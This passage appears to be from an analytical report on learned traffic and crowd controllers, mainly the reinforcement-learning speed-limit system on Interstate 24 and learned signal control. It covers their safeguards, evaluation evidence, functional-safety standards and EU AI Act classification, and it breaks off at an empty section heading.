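About 250 of the Kumbh Mela's 2,750 cameras had AI software, according to officials quoted in DT Next's *AI-based surveillance to boost safety of pilgrims at Kumbh Mela, say officials*. The system estimated people per square metre at the bathing places and the flow of people into the site, and alerted staff based on preset danger thresholds. Police in a control centre radioed the information to teams on the ground.

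An anonymous senior official said in Context's *Did AI fail to prevent fatal stampede at India's Kumbh festival?* (2025) that the cameras had sent timely alerts from every junction, but there were too few police on the ground to prevent a jam. If so, the counting worked well enough but the response failed, and a more accurate counter would not have fixed the shortage of police.

Amit Kumar, the police officer in charge of the control centre, emphasised other causes, telling reporters that the crowd was larger than expected and that pilgrims had broken through barriers. Kumar also hoped to revise the alert thresholds once the festival's data had been analysed. A threshold that is too high would be a separate failure from a bad count or a slow response, because it can delay a warning even when the count is perfect.

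The officials were defending their own operation, and neither report gives the densities that the system measured or the times of its alerts, so a counting error remains possible. Neither report explains how the developers trained the software, so it is unclear whether they used reinforcement learning. The crush is evidence about how organisers use crowd monitoring, but not for or against any of the rewards above.

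In July 2026, one person suffocated and more than a hundred went to hospital after overcrowding at a temple festival in Puri. The Week's *Puri Rath Yatra* (2026) reports that nearly 13,000 police and a CCTV system with AI capabilities were in place, but not whether the system counted the crowd or raised an alarm.

Organisers in India are nevertheless planning more such systems. Jagran's *माघ मेले की हाईटेक सुरक्षा* (2026) reports plans for 450 AI-equipped cameras at the next Magh Mela, an annual festival in Prayagraj. Officials have proposed about 5,500 cameras for the 2027 Kumbh in Nashik, according to Sajgure's *Nashik* (2026). If the organisers keep the footage and every count, threshold, alert and police response, investigators could recount the crowd after an accident and find out which step failed.

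## Evidence from systems in service

Since 8 March 2024, a policy trained by reinforcement learning has set the speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville. It controls 67 overhead signs, about half a mile apart in each direction, on a road that carries more than 160,000 vehicles a day. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment*, describe the system as the first of its kind in the field. Their team at Vanderbilt University built the controller.

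The limits are mainly meant to prevent rear-end crashes. A driver who meets a stationary queue at 70 mph has to brake hard, so the signs before the queue lower the limit in 10 mph steps from 60 to 30 mph. Fixed rules controlled the signs from June 2023 until the policy replaced them.

### A reward with no crashes in it

One neural network chooses the speed limit for every sign. For each sign, it receives five numbers: the traffic speed and occupancy (the share of time a vehicle is in front of the detector) at the sign's own detector and at the next one upstream, plus the limit just chosen for the next sign downstream. It then picks 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. It starts at the downstream end of the road so that each sign's limit can step up from the limit at the sign ahead.

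Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues (2023), in *MARVEL*, give the reward as a weighted sum of three parts:

| Part | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | 0.2 | −10 if traffic moves at 35 mph or less and the sign shows anything but 30, otherwise 0 |
| Safety | 0.3 | A bonus for most permitted steps; −2 for every 10 mph of difference if the sign is more than 10 mph above the next one downstream |
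| Mobility | 0.5 | (exp(v/70) − 1)/(e − 1), where v is the traffic speed in mph, capped at 70 |

Suppose traffic is crawling past a sign at 20 mph and the next sign downstream shows 30. After weighting, three of the possible choices earn the following:

| Limit shown | Adaptability | Safety | Mobility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 40 | −2 | 0 | 0.10 | −1.90 |
| 70 | −2 | −2.4 | 0.10 | −4.30 |

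The mobility part is the same in every row because it depends on how fast the traffic is moving, regardless of what the sign shows. A limit can change it only if drivers respond. In training, only 5 percent of simulated drivers obeyed the signs, although each of them also slowed the cars behind.

The reward does not include crashes or hard braking. Its safety term depends only on the pattern of speed limits shown on the signs, so it would be just as high if every driver ignored them. The term is therefore a proxy for safety, and only data from the road can show whether higher values go with fewer crashes.

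Zhang and colleagues trained the network in the commercial simulator TransModeler, on seven miles of four-lane road with eight controlled signs upstream of a busy on-ramp. Traffic was heavy for an hour and then fell by half. They then copied the trained network to 34 signs on 17 simulated miles and compared it with the older rules. The table shows the average length of the longest queue, in miles.

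| Drivers who obey | All signs at 70 | Older rules | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (heavier traffic) | 4.8 | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 8.7 | 3.6 |
| 100% | 1.6 | 11.9 | 6.5 |

The abstract reports a 58.6 percent improvement in mobility over the older rules, which matches the middle row. The improvement falls to 14 percent when 5 percent of drivers obey the signs, which is the level the team expected on the real road. In every row, leaving the signs at 70 gave the shortest queue. Zhang and colleagues expected this because their simulated bottleneck loses no capacity when a queue forms, so slowing traffic upstream has no benefit.

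But the lower speed limits smoothed the traffic. A measure of how sharply speed changes along the road fell from 0.43 to 0.18 under the policy, with 5 percent of drivers obeying the limits, and to 0.17 under the older rules. In the simulations, the policy therefore produced shorter queues than the older rules, with about the same safety.

### The mask and the safety guards

The US manual on traffic signs forbids speed limit changes of more than 10 mph between neighbouring signs that warn of slowing traffic. The reward discourages larger changes but doesn't rule them out. When all simulated drivers obeyed the limits, the policy still broke the rule about twice per run. The team therefore added an action mask that removes any limit more than 10 mph above the next one downstream.

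Three safety guards then check the result. A safety guard is a fixed rule that replaces the policy's output when it breaks a requirement.

- **Speed matching** keeps the limit close to the actual traffic speed. If the policy picks 30, the guard substitutes the traffic speed rounded up to the next multiple of 10, but never goes more than 10 above the next sign downstream. With traffic at 43 mph and a downstream sign at 30, a choice of 30 becomes 40. If the policy picks 70 on a crowded road, the guard substitutes the rounded traffic speed.
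- **The maximum limit** applies on stretches with a permanent limit of 55 or 65, or where operators have set a lower one, for example for roadworks. The guard lowers anything above it.
- **The debounce rule** prevents a single high limit between two lower ones, such as 30, 60, 50. The 2025 paper lowers the middle sign to 50, the higher of its neighbours. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, give a formula that lowers it to 30. Either the rule changed or one formula has a misprint.

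The traffic control centre required speed matching because it wanted speed limits that it could easily explain to drivers. The team acknowledges that this requirement rules out more ambitious attempts to dissolve traffic waves, but it also restricts how strangely a learned policy can behave. However, the speed-matching guard acts only when the policy chooses 30 or 70, and the other two guards only lower limits, so if the policy showed 40 on an empty road, none of the three would raise it.

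The order of the safeguards also matters because the system applies the maximum limit after the mask. If one sign has a roadworks limit of 50, the sign before it could still show 70 unless operators lower that one as well. The control centre's software makes a final check before it posts anything.

### Two months of live data before launch

From 1 January to 8 March 2024, the policy ran in an open-loop test. It received live data, and the system recorded its decisions without applying them. On 8 January it selected lower speed limits behind a crash, although it had never trained on one. Such a test can reveal bad choices, but it can't show how drivers would respond, because they never see the limits.

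Each new version of the software runs on live data at Vanderbilt for about a month, then has to pass a checklist of responses while connected to the state's traffic software. Engineers diagnose faults using a copy of the live system that runs at Vanderbilt. By December 2024 the team had made 16 releases, some of which refined the speed limit algorithm, so results for the policy may cover several versions.

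The 2024 paper also measured how far the real road differs from the simulator by comparing samples of the policy's inputs from ten simulated runs and ten real rush hours. The simulated samples closely resembled one another and the real ones varied more, but the difference between the two groups was larger than the variation within either. The timing of the data also changed, from detector reports every 60 seconds in training to new readings every 30 seconds on the road, averaged over the past 90 seconds.

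The Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025) describes the system as now learning from real-world conditions. The Vanderbilt papers instead describe a policy trained in simulation and installed directly on the road. *MARVEL* lists training on road data only as future work.

### How often the policy's choice stood

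Between 8 March and 8 September 2024, the system logged 34,032,683 decisions. One decision per sign every 30 seconds would total about 35.5 million, so roughly 4 percent are missing, because of either outages or gaps in the logs. The table shows how often the policy's choice reached the sign without any guard changing it.

| | All signs | Signs with a 70 mph maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound, whole day | 81.3% | 98.4% |
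| Westbound, peak | 78.4% | 93.0% |
| Eastbound, whole day | 87.4% | 97.6% |
| Eastbound, peak | 84.4% | 86.5% |

The two columns differ because the training environment let every sign show 70. In light traffic the policy picks 70 everywhere, and the guard has to correct it at signs with a lower maximum. These corrections account for 16.1 percent of westbound decisions and 9.6 percent of eastbound ones. They are harmless, but they come from an error in the environment specification, and adding each sign's maximum to the action mask would make them unnecessary.

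The high share of unaltered choices is weak evidence for Zhang and colleagues' claim that the policy is robust to the gap between simulator and road. Traffic is light for much of the day, when 70 is the right limit and even a sign stuck at 70 would need no correction. In the eastbound peak, when the choice matters most, the guards replaced about one choice in seven at ordinary signs. A choice also counts as unaltered if the mask had already removed the limit the policy would have preferred.

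### Warnings judged by cameras

To find out whether the speed limits were useful, Zhang and colleagues checked whether the signs warned drivers in time. When a sign showed 30 mph, they counted the warning as correct if a vehicle that had just passed it slowed to below 30 before the next sign, and as false if the vehicle never dropped to 40 or below.

They applied this test to seven westbound signs on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. The signs stand on a 4.2-mile stretch where 276 cameras track individual vehicles, providing much more detailed data than the roadside radar the policy normally uses.

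| Controller | Input | Judged by | Situations with a correct warning | Warnings that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Radar | Radar | 98.0% | 8.0% |
| Policy | Radar | Cameras | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Older rules | Radar | Cameras | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| Policy | Cameras | Cameras | 94.0% | 0.8% |

The system missed 2 percent of the situations that called for a warning when evaluated against its own radar data, but 11.4 percent when evaluated against camera data. The radar data are averages over all lanes and over time, so a short wave of slow traffic can vanish from them. The policy then fails to warn of it, and an evaluation based on the same data does not count the miss. Fewer warnings were false when evaluated against the camera data, probably because the radar had also missed slow traffic that made some warnings correct.

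The comparison with the older rules is the best evidence in the policy's favour. The policy missed 11.4 percent of situations and the rules missed 25.6 percent, with about the same share of false warnings, so the policy didn't do better merely by showing 30 at every opportunity. Learning may not explain the whole difference, however. The older rules respond only after traffic has been past a threshold for some time, and a shorter wait might have closed part of the gap. The rules also ran in open loop, on traffic that the policy's limits had already influenced.

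The cameras are independent of the radar but not of the team, because Vanderbilt runs them and the people who built the controller did the analysis. Still, the team chose to use a second set of instruments, and this showed that the 98 percent figure was too favorable.

Zhang and colleagues also labelled 546 unusual traffic jams by hand, most from the months before and just after the launch. On average, the policy lowered a speed limit less than a minute after the jam began, compared with 2.15 minutes for the older rules. The control centre took more than nine minutes to log an incident, and some of its staff now treat an unexpected low limit as a hint to check the cameras. However, the start times come from the radar, so any jams the radar registered late would make both algorithms look faster than they were.

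### What happened to crashes

The 2025 paper compares the year before the signs went live in June 2023 with the year after. For the earlier year, the team ran old radar data through the algorithm to work out when it would have lowered the limits.

| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits lowered | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Limits at maximum | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
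| Both together | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

(A secondary crash is one that follows from an earlier incident, for example in the queue behind it.)

Total crashes hardly changed, although traffic grew by 6.6 percent. The abstract nevertheless reports that the system reduced the crash rate by 26 percent. The paper doesn't show the calculation, but 26 is the gap between the 14 percent fall in crashes in slow traffic and the 12 percent rise in crashes in free-flowing traffic. This assumes that, without the signs, crashes in slow traffic would also have risen by 12 percent. Even then, they would have risen from 18.4 to 20.7, and the actual figure of 15.8 is only about 24 percent below that.

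The result also depends heavily on how the team sorted the crashes. If 2.6 crashes a month moved from the second row to the first in the later year, the 14 percent fall and nearly all of the rise would disappear. Such errors are plausible because the team used actual sign records for one year and reconstructed ones for the other. Gu and Han (2025), in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, judged the old radar data too limited for a full picture of conditions before the signs and used another supplier's data.

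Most importantly, these figures are weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because the learned policy was in control for only the last 104 days (28 percent) of the later year, which ran from June 2023 to June 2024. Zhang and colleagues pooled the data from both algorithms to get a larger sample.

The state's report splits the period into phases and uses police crash records to compare each phase with the average for the same dates in earlier years.

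| Phase | All primary crashes | Rear-end crashes |
|---|---|---|
| New signs, before the decision system (June to September 2023) | 448 → 369 (−18%) | 198 → 164 (−17%) |
| Decision system with fixed rules (September 2023 to February 2024) | 827 → 822 (−1%) | 359 → 359 (0%) |
| Learned policy (March to December 2024) | 1,528 → 1,283 (−16%) | 662 → 510 (−23%) |

A fall of 245 crashes is too large to be chance, and rear-end crashes, which the signs are meant to prevent, fell most under the policy, which is encouraging. But total crashes fell slightly more in the first phase, before the policy was installed, and the phases cover different seasons. Lane-closure signs and faster clearance of incidents may also have reduced crashes.

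Serious-injury crashes rose from 27 to 30 under the policy and fatal crashes fell from 9 to 8, both well within ordinary variation. The report also puts the cost of crashes in this phase $32 million, or 14 percent, higher than before and attributes the increase to serious injuries. At the report's own prices, three more serious-injury crashes cost less than $4 million and one fewer fatal crash saves $13 million, so these changes can't explain the increase.

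Neighbouring roads give some idea of what would have happened anyway. Between July 2023 and June 2024, crashes on Interstate 24 were 2 percent below their earlier yearly average, while on two similar roads near Nashville they were 13 percent above it. This suggests that something on Interstate 24 helped, but the older rules were in use for most of that time.

Variable speed limit signs can work well without any learning. Zhang and colleagues cite an evaluation of Belgian motorways by De Pauw and colleagues, which found 18 percent fewer injury crashes and 20 percent fewer rear-end crashes after variable limits were introduced. On Interstate 95 in Virginia, fatal and injury crash rates fell by 22 percent, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Variable Speed Limit System Implemented on a 15-Mile Section of I-95* (2026). To credit reinforcement learning with an improvement,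 evaluators would have to show that the learned policy does better than a good rule-based system on the same road.

Tennessee could compare the two algorithms directly by randomly choosing which one controls the signs each day, since both can run on the same live data. The state didn't want to switch the signs off for an experiment because drivers would have lost any benefit, but this test would keep a warning system running every day. Operators could use the cameras to compare hard braking under each algorithm, since hard braking is far more common than crashes.

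Caveats are being lost as results are reported. The full title of the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) says that the system "led to" a 14 percent reduction in crashes. That figure covers only crashes that occurred while speed limits were lowered. Total crashes were flat that year, and fixed rules controlled the signs most of the time.

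### Slower journeys and a disputed return

Gu and Han, at the University of Tennessee, found smaller safety gains than the Vanderbilt team. After the variable speed limits and lane signs began operating, rear-end crashes fell by 14.0 percent and secondary crashes by 13.8 percent, compared with 50 percent in the earlier analysis.

They also found that rush-hour congestion now starts 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasts 30 to 60 minutes longer, probably because the system is set to slow traffic early and cautiously. According to state figures, the average journey in the policy's first ten months took 23.5 minutes westbound, up from 21.9, and 23.6 minutes eastbound, up from 22.9. Traffic grew by about 8 percent over roughly the same period, which explains some of the increase, but the simulations also predicted longer queues than if the signs were left at 70. Gu and Han report that travel times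 and reliability improved in the second year, perhaps as drivers got used to the signs.

The estimated returns also differ, at $4.98 per dollar spent in the state's report and $1.13 in Gu and Han's evaluation. This is partly because the state counts 15 years of benefits, discounted at 3.1 percent a year, while Gu and Han count 10 years at 7 percent. The state also values the crashes avoided at $29.8 million a year, about three times Gu and Han's figure, and $13.2 million of that comes from a single death avoided. Both ratios include the signs and other roadside equipment, so neither measures the return on the learned policy alone.

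Gu and Han also warn that drivers may learn to ignore the limits if nobody enforces them, which would weaken the system even if the policy stayed the same. They add that outside consultants hold much of the operating data, which makes independent evaluation difficult.

### Crashes that nobody recorded

If a learned controller had contributed to a crash, the crash might not appear in the records. According to the Tennessee Department of Transportation, the control centre's database contained 56 percent of the crashes that cameras on Interstate 24 detected over about five months. The police database contained 45 percent, and 36 percent were in neither.

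When a learned controller misses a warning and a driver runs into a queue, the crash looks like any other rear-end crash until somebody compares its time and place with the sign's log. A lack of incident reports about learned controllers would therefore be poor evidence that they are safe. The team matched crashes to sign logs for its before-and-after study, and it could use the same method to count the crashes that followed a missed warning.

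### Cars and traffic signals

Learned controllers have also been tested inside vehicles on Interstate 24. In November 2022, Jang and colleagues put them in 100 vehicles to smooth out stop-and-go waves. Zhang and colleagues call this the largest field test of automated vehicles for that purpose. A controller that drives a car doesn't depend on people obeying a sign. But the test was only a trial, so it can't show how reliably such controllers work over months of faults, software updates and changing traffic.

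Chen, Fang and Sadeh (2022) wrote in *The Real Deal* that, to their knowledge, nobody had ever deployed a learned traffic signal controller. Newer claims of deployment need checking for the training method, because "AI" can also refer to software that was not trained. Tennessee's report, for example, calls its software artificial intelligence even in the phase when it followed fixed rules.

Chen and colleagues identified four obstacles, and the speed limit system gives some idea of which ones engineers can overcome.

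The first problem is unreliable detection. In one cited review, 67 percent of papers on learned signals didn't specify where the controller's data would come from. Wire loops wear out, and video detectors lose accuracy at night and in bad weather. On Interstate 24, engineers calibrated the radar by hand, and software fills in missing readings. That was enough to run the system, but the radar data is coarse, and the same policy would have missed about half as many warnings with camera data.

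Many learned signal controllers exchange information with their neighbours, and Chen and colleagues note that poor connections can delay or lose it. The speed limit system largely avoids this problem because one program chooses the limits for all the signs. City signals usually have a controller at each junction, supervised by regional and central controllers, and a learned version would have to handle failed links between them.

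Authorities also need to know that a controller will follow the rules, and why it makes its choices. The mask and guards show that engineers can enforce any rule they can write down, but explaining the policy's choices is harder. In *MARVEL*, Zhang and colleagues measured which inputs mattered most for six kinds of speed limit change, with only five examples of each. The results looked sensible. For instance, the policy gave weight to the downstream sign when traffic was slowing. But 30 examples can't rule out odd behaviour in rare conditions.

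The last obstacle is the variety of people who use a junction. An interstate without pedestrians or cyclists provides no evidence on this. Of 160 papers on learned signals, three accounted for vehicles other than private ones and one accounted for pedestrians. The review in *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* suggests that this has changed little.

Real traffic signals have to handle many situations that these simulations leave out. Many signals give pedestrians a few seconds' head start before cars may turn, but Chen and colleagues knew of no learned controller that could choose to do this. When a fire engine approaches, a preset routine takes over the lights, and an ordinary controller then takes several cycles to recover. A learned controller would resume control with queues that it hadn't caused and that may never have occurred in its training.

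## Reliability requirements for public use

Before installing a learned controller at a junction used by pedestrians, buses and fire engines, an authority needs evidence about both performance and safety. Performance is mostly a matter of averages, such as the delay per vehicle. If a new controller adds three seconds to the average wait, drivers lose time, but engineers can restore the old timings. Safety depends on preventing events that should never happen, above all simultaneous green lights for conflicting streams of traffic. A controller that did this for one second a year could kill someone without noticeably changing the average delay.

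### What the signal cabinet already prevents

The roadside cabinet at a typical American junction contains a controller and a separate conflict monitor. The controller selects which lights to show and enforces the minimum green and clearance times. The conflict monitor measures the voltages on the wires to the lamps and compares them with a stored list of movements that may run together. If two conflicting movements have green at once for about half a second, the monitor disconnects the controller from the lamps and sets the signals flashing. Drivers must treat flashing red as a stop sign. The monitor also reacts to a yellow that is too short and to a signal with no lamp lit.

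The monitor checks what the lamps show, so it works the same way whether a fault came from a damaged wire, a bad timing plan or a neural network. It is also simple enough to test completely. At the crossroads with eight movements, each either has green or doesn't, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Only 17 are allowed: no green at all, any one movement alone, or one of the eight permitted pairs. A technician's test set can apply the other 239 and confirm that the monitor trips every time.

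Junctions under central control have another fallback. If the remote computer stops sending instructions, the local controller returns to a fixed or actuated plan stored in the cabinet. If a learned policy crashed, the junction would therefore run roughly as it did before the policy was installed. A policy that keeps sending plausible requests based on frozen detector data is harder to catch, because checking that messages are still arriving would not reveal the fault.

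A busy junction handles much less traffic when its signals flash and it operates as a four-way stop. A signal that trips into flashing mode every afternoon is therefore not reliable, even though it avoids conflicting greens.

### A logic unit in Lemgo

Müller, Rangras and colleagues (2021) built this separation into training in *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*. Their system, LemgoRL, simulates a congested junction in the German town of Lemgo, using the numbers of cars, lorries, buses, cyclists and pedestrians that the team counted there one afternoon.

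Every second, the policy requests one of seven phases from a logic unit that traffic engineers wrote in LISA, a commercial program for designing real signal controllers. If a change would cut short the green time pedestrians need to cross, the unit ignores the request and keeps the current phase. The unit runs permitted transitions itself, with the correct gap between each pair of conflicting streams. The policy cannot choose the all-red phase used in some transitions. It can reach the priority left turn from the west only after a few seconds in another phase, while oncoming traffic clears.

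Because the unit was present throughout training, the policy could learn which requests have no effect. Its inputs include the phase it is requesting and how long it has been requesting it. Adding the same unit after training would be just as safe, but the policy would not have been trained with blocked requests.

In 20 simulated test runs, Müller and colleagues measured the following average waits:

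| Controller | Vehicles | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time, current afternoon timings | 96.1 s | 16.2 s |
| Greedy rule (shortest immediate queue) | 63.1 s | 8.2 s |
| Learned policy | 37.9 s | 2.0 s |

Two seconds is too short a wait for someone who arrives at a red light, so the pedestrian figure probably includes moments when nobody was waiting. The comparison also included no actuated controller, and only the learned policy was designed to consider pedestrians. The policy's performance under realistic rules is encouraging, but the results come from a simulator, and the real junction lacked the sensors that the policy needs. The team planned to add cameras or radar and install the system there.

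### Legal but harmful timing

A logic unit can enforce only the rules it is given. None of the rules that Müller and colleagues describe limits how long a driver can wait, so the unit would never block a policy's repeated requests to keep the main street green.

A policy can also do harm by changing phase too often. Suppose the minimum green is 7 seconds and each change takes 5.6 seconds of clearance, both within the ranges in the federal timing manual. A policy that switches at every opportunity shows green 56 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for a policy with 40-second greens. If traffic needs green 70 percent of the time, queues grow without limit under the first policy and clear under the second. Each signal still complies with the rules under the first policy, and the conflict monitor does not trip.

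Long queues and waits can become a safety problem. Queues may extend from a motorway exit back into fast traffic, or across a railway line, and pedestrians who wait several minutes start crossing on red. Engineers can add rules to prevent this, such as a maximum red time or a detector on the exit ramp that forces a green. These rules cover only the dangers engineers think of, and each one reduces the range of signal timings the policy was meant to choose from.

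### Safety integrity levels

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly. The general international standard for it, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For equipment in continuous use, each level sets a limit on dangerous failures per hour.

If dangerous failures occur independently at a rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). This falls to 5 percent when λT is 3, so T hours without a dangerous failure give 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/T. Demonstrating a limit of r dangerous failures per hour therefore takes 3/r hours without one. The last column shows how long the 67 speed limit signs on Interstate 24 would need to collect that many hours.

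| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 67 signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 6 months |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 5 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 51 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 511 years |

Zhang and colleagues published a six-month record of 34,032,683 decisions, or about 283,600 hours of sign operation at 30 seconds per decision. If none of the decisions were dangerous, the upper bound on the dangerous failure rate would be 3/283,600, or 1.06 in 100,000 per hour. This is slightly too high for the lowest level, which about ten more days without a dangerous decision would have met. With a single dangerous failure, meeting that level would have required about 474,000 hours.

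The calculation favors the policy because it treats the 67 signs as independent. They all use the same neural network and respond to the same traffic, so they are unlikely to fail independently. Treating the whole road as one system leaves about 4,400 hours and raises the bound to 68 in 100,000. The team also released new software during the period, and evidence about one version doesn't automatically apply to the next.

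No one classified all 34 million decisions as safe or dangerous, and an authority has to define a dangerous failure before it can count any. If a missing warning before a queue counts, the policy had many dangerous failures, since cameras showed that it missed about one situation in nine. If only a forbidden jump between neighbouring limits counts, it may have had none, but only because the mask blocks such jumps.

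More hours alone would not satisfy the standard either. Hardware fails at random, but a software fault occurs every time a certain input arrives, so IEC 61508 also sets requirements for how engineers specify, write, review and test software. These are hard to apply to a neural network because nobody wrote the rule it follows. Testing every possible input is also impossible. A junction with ten lanes and between 0 and 20 cars in each has about 17 trillion combinations of queues, even before counting how long each light has been green.

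Certifying the guard is much easier. Engineers can assume the worst case, in which the policy constantly requests conflicting greens. Even then, conflicts reach the street only when the guard fails, so the safety claim doesn't depend on the policy or its training. The guard's failure rate still matters across a city. A thousand junctions together run for 8.76 million hours a year, so one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours would mean about 88 a year, while one per 10 million hours would mean roughly one a year.

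This argument holds only if the guard is independent of the policy. A monitor that measures lamp voltages meets this condition. A guard that relies on the same road sensors as the policy can be wrong at the same moment, and any rule based on measured speeds or queues carries this risk.

### Alarms that are rarely needed

IEC 61508 uses a different measure for protection that is needed less than once a year, as a crowd alarm at a small venue might be. SIL 1 then means failing fewer than 1 in 10 of the times it is needed, and SIL 2 fewer than 1 in 100. To show SIL 1 with 95 percent confidence, a counter would have to detect 29 dangerous crowds out of 29, because a counter that misses one in ten would detect all 29 less than 5 percent of the time (0.9²⁹ = 0.047). SIL 2 would require 299 out of 299. Few organisers have 29 independent recordings of dangerous crowding from their own cameras, and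 they cannot safely create them.

The safety function also includes the people who respond. If the counter works 9 times in 10 and police then reach the right gate in time 7 times in 10, the whole system works 63 percent of the time. At the Kumbh Mela, officials blamed the police response.

### Standards for signal controllers and for AI

The European standard EN 12675 sets functional safety requirements for traffic signal controllers, and EN 50556 covers signal systems more broadly, including their design, testing, installation and maintenance. Both standards deal with the equipment and the lights it shows, and largely leave out how the timings are chosen. A learned policy that only sends requests to a conforming controller can therefore leave the controller's safety case mostly unchanged. If the policy ran inside the controller and drove the lamps directly, the safety case would have to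 cover the policy too.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, covers AI that performs a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. LemgoRL is an example of conventional protection around a learned controller. The report also distinguishes between AI technology that existing safety standards can cover, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no adequate methods are known. It contains guidance but no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot obtain a certificate against it.

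### Traffic lights under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets strict conditions for the use of high-risk systems, which include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic. Since 27 July 2026, an amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has defined a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. AI used solely for performance optimisation unrelated to safety does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

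The purpose is the one the provider declares, according to the explanatory text in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The lawmakers thought the old definition risked putting too many systems in the high-risk class.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as an example of a high-risk system, although most learned signal controllers are designed to reduce queues and delay. The guidelines also list a controller that gives some road users priority and communicates with them, and warn that its malfunction could cause gridlock, block ambulances or make crashes more likely.

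A manufacturer could still argue that its controller falls outside the category. The same guidelines exclude AI that only optimises efficiency, and under them assessors should consider whether a backup system would prevent the harm, as a conflict monitor does for conflicting green signals. The Act's text in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* also describes infrastructure safety components as protective systems that the infrastructure can function without. This description fits a fire alarm better than a program that chooses the next green signal.

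The argument is weaker than it looks because a conflict monitor does nothing to prevent gridlock or a blocked ambulance. The amended law covers systems whose failure endangers people, whatever their purpose, so a controller that changes real lights is probably covered. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are a non-binding draft from May 2026, before the amendment, and note that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

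The draft also limits the high-risk category to systems whose operator is a road authority or traffic operator that a member state has designated as a critical entity under a separate law on the resilience of essential services. The same controller could therefore be high-risk in one city but not in another. Governments may keep these designations confidential, so the European Commission suggests that operators put the requirements into their purchasing contracts without giving the reason.

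The table shows how these rules apply to the kinds of system in this field, assuming a designated operator. The classification is an inference where the guidelines have no matching example.

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that changes traffic lights | Probably | Listed in the draft as an example |
| Policy that sets speed limits to prevent crashes | Very probably | Its purpose is to reduce a risk to people |
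| Traffic analysis that changes nothing by itself | No | Listed in the draft as outside |
| Passenger forecast used by planners | Probably not | No direct link to physical harm |
| Forecast built into a signal controller | Probably | Assessed together with the controller |
| Crowd counter that raises an alarm | Probably not | Festivals and squares are not on the list of infrastructure |

The entry for passenger forecasts relies on examples from electricity. The *Critical Infrastructure* page of the European Commission's online guide excludes energy demand forecasts from the category. It also excludes forecasts of grid imbalance that could mislead market players and so affect grid stability, because the link to harm is indirect. The link between a bus passenger forecast and physical harm is even less direct.

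The Act also has a high-risk category for identifying people from their bodies or faces, but the draft excludes a thermal camera that only counts train passengers. A crowd counter used as a crush alarm could therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, even though its failure might kill more people than the failure of any single traffic signal. Organisers who want it tested to the same standard will have to require that themselves.

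### What high-risk status requires

Providers of high-risk systems must declare how accurate their systems are and how they measured that accuracy. This requirement suits crowd counters and forecasters, because their outputs can be compared with a correct value. There is no correct value for a signal policy, so its provider would have to declare something like the delay on each traffic movement compared with the delay under a well-tuned actuated controller.

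The system must also be as resilient as possible to faults and errors, both in itself and in its surroundings. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. If the system keeps learning in service, the provider must address feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect later inputs. For example, a signal-control policy could give a side street too little green time, causing drivers to avoid it, and then learn from the reduced traffic that the street is quiet.

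"As resilient as possible" sets no failure rate, unlike the safety integrity levels. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal shortcomings in these provisions and difficulties in applying them to current machine learning. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, and providers that follow them will be presumed to comply. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which is kept up to date. The high-risk rules for road traffic apply from 2 December 2027.

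People must also be able to oversee the system. Under the draft guidelines, adding human oversight does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because oversight is one of the duties of that class. Nobody can approve a signal decision every few seconds, so in practice oversight means having an operator on duty who can see when the policy is behaving oddly and switch to the stored plan.

### Acceptance in the United States

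American federal rules mostly cover what drivers see and how agencies buy equipment. The Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices recommends a yellow light lasting 3 to 6 seconds and allows a conflict monitor to switch signals to flashing operation at any time. It does not specify how software should choose the next phase, and the federal government does not license timing algorithms.

A federal regulation on intelligent transport projects, 23 CFR 940.11, also requires a systems engineering analysis for projects paid for from the Highway Trust Fund. The analysis has to define requirements, compare alternatives, identify test procedures and plan for operation and maintenance. An agency could use it to demand nearly all the evidence below, but the regulation doesn't mention reinforcement learning or set a pass mark. The state or city that owns the signals decides what is good enough. In Tennessee,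 the people running the project came up with the month of live trials and the response checklist.

### Measuring whether training is reliable

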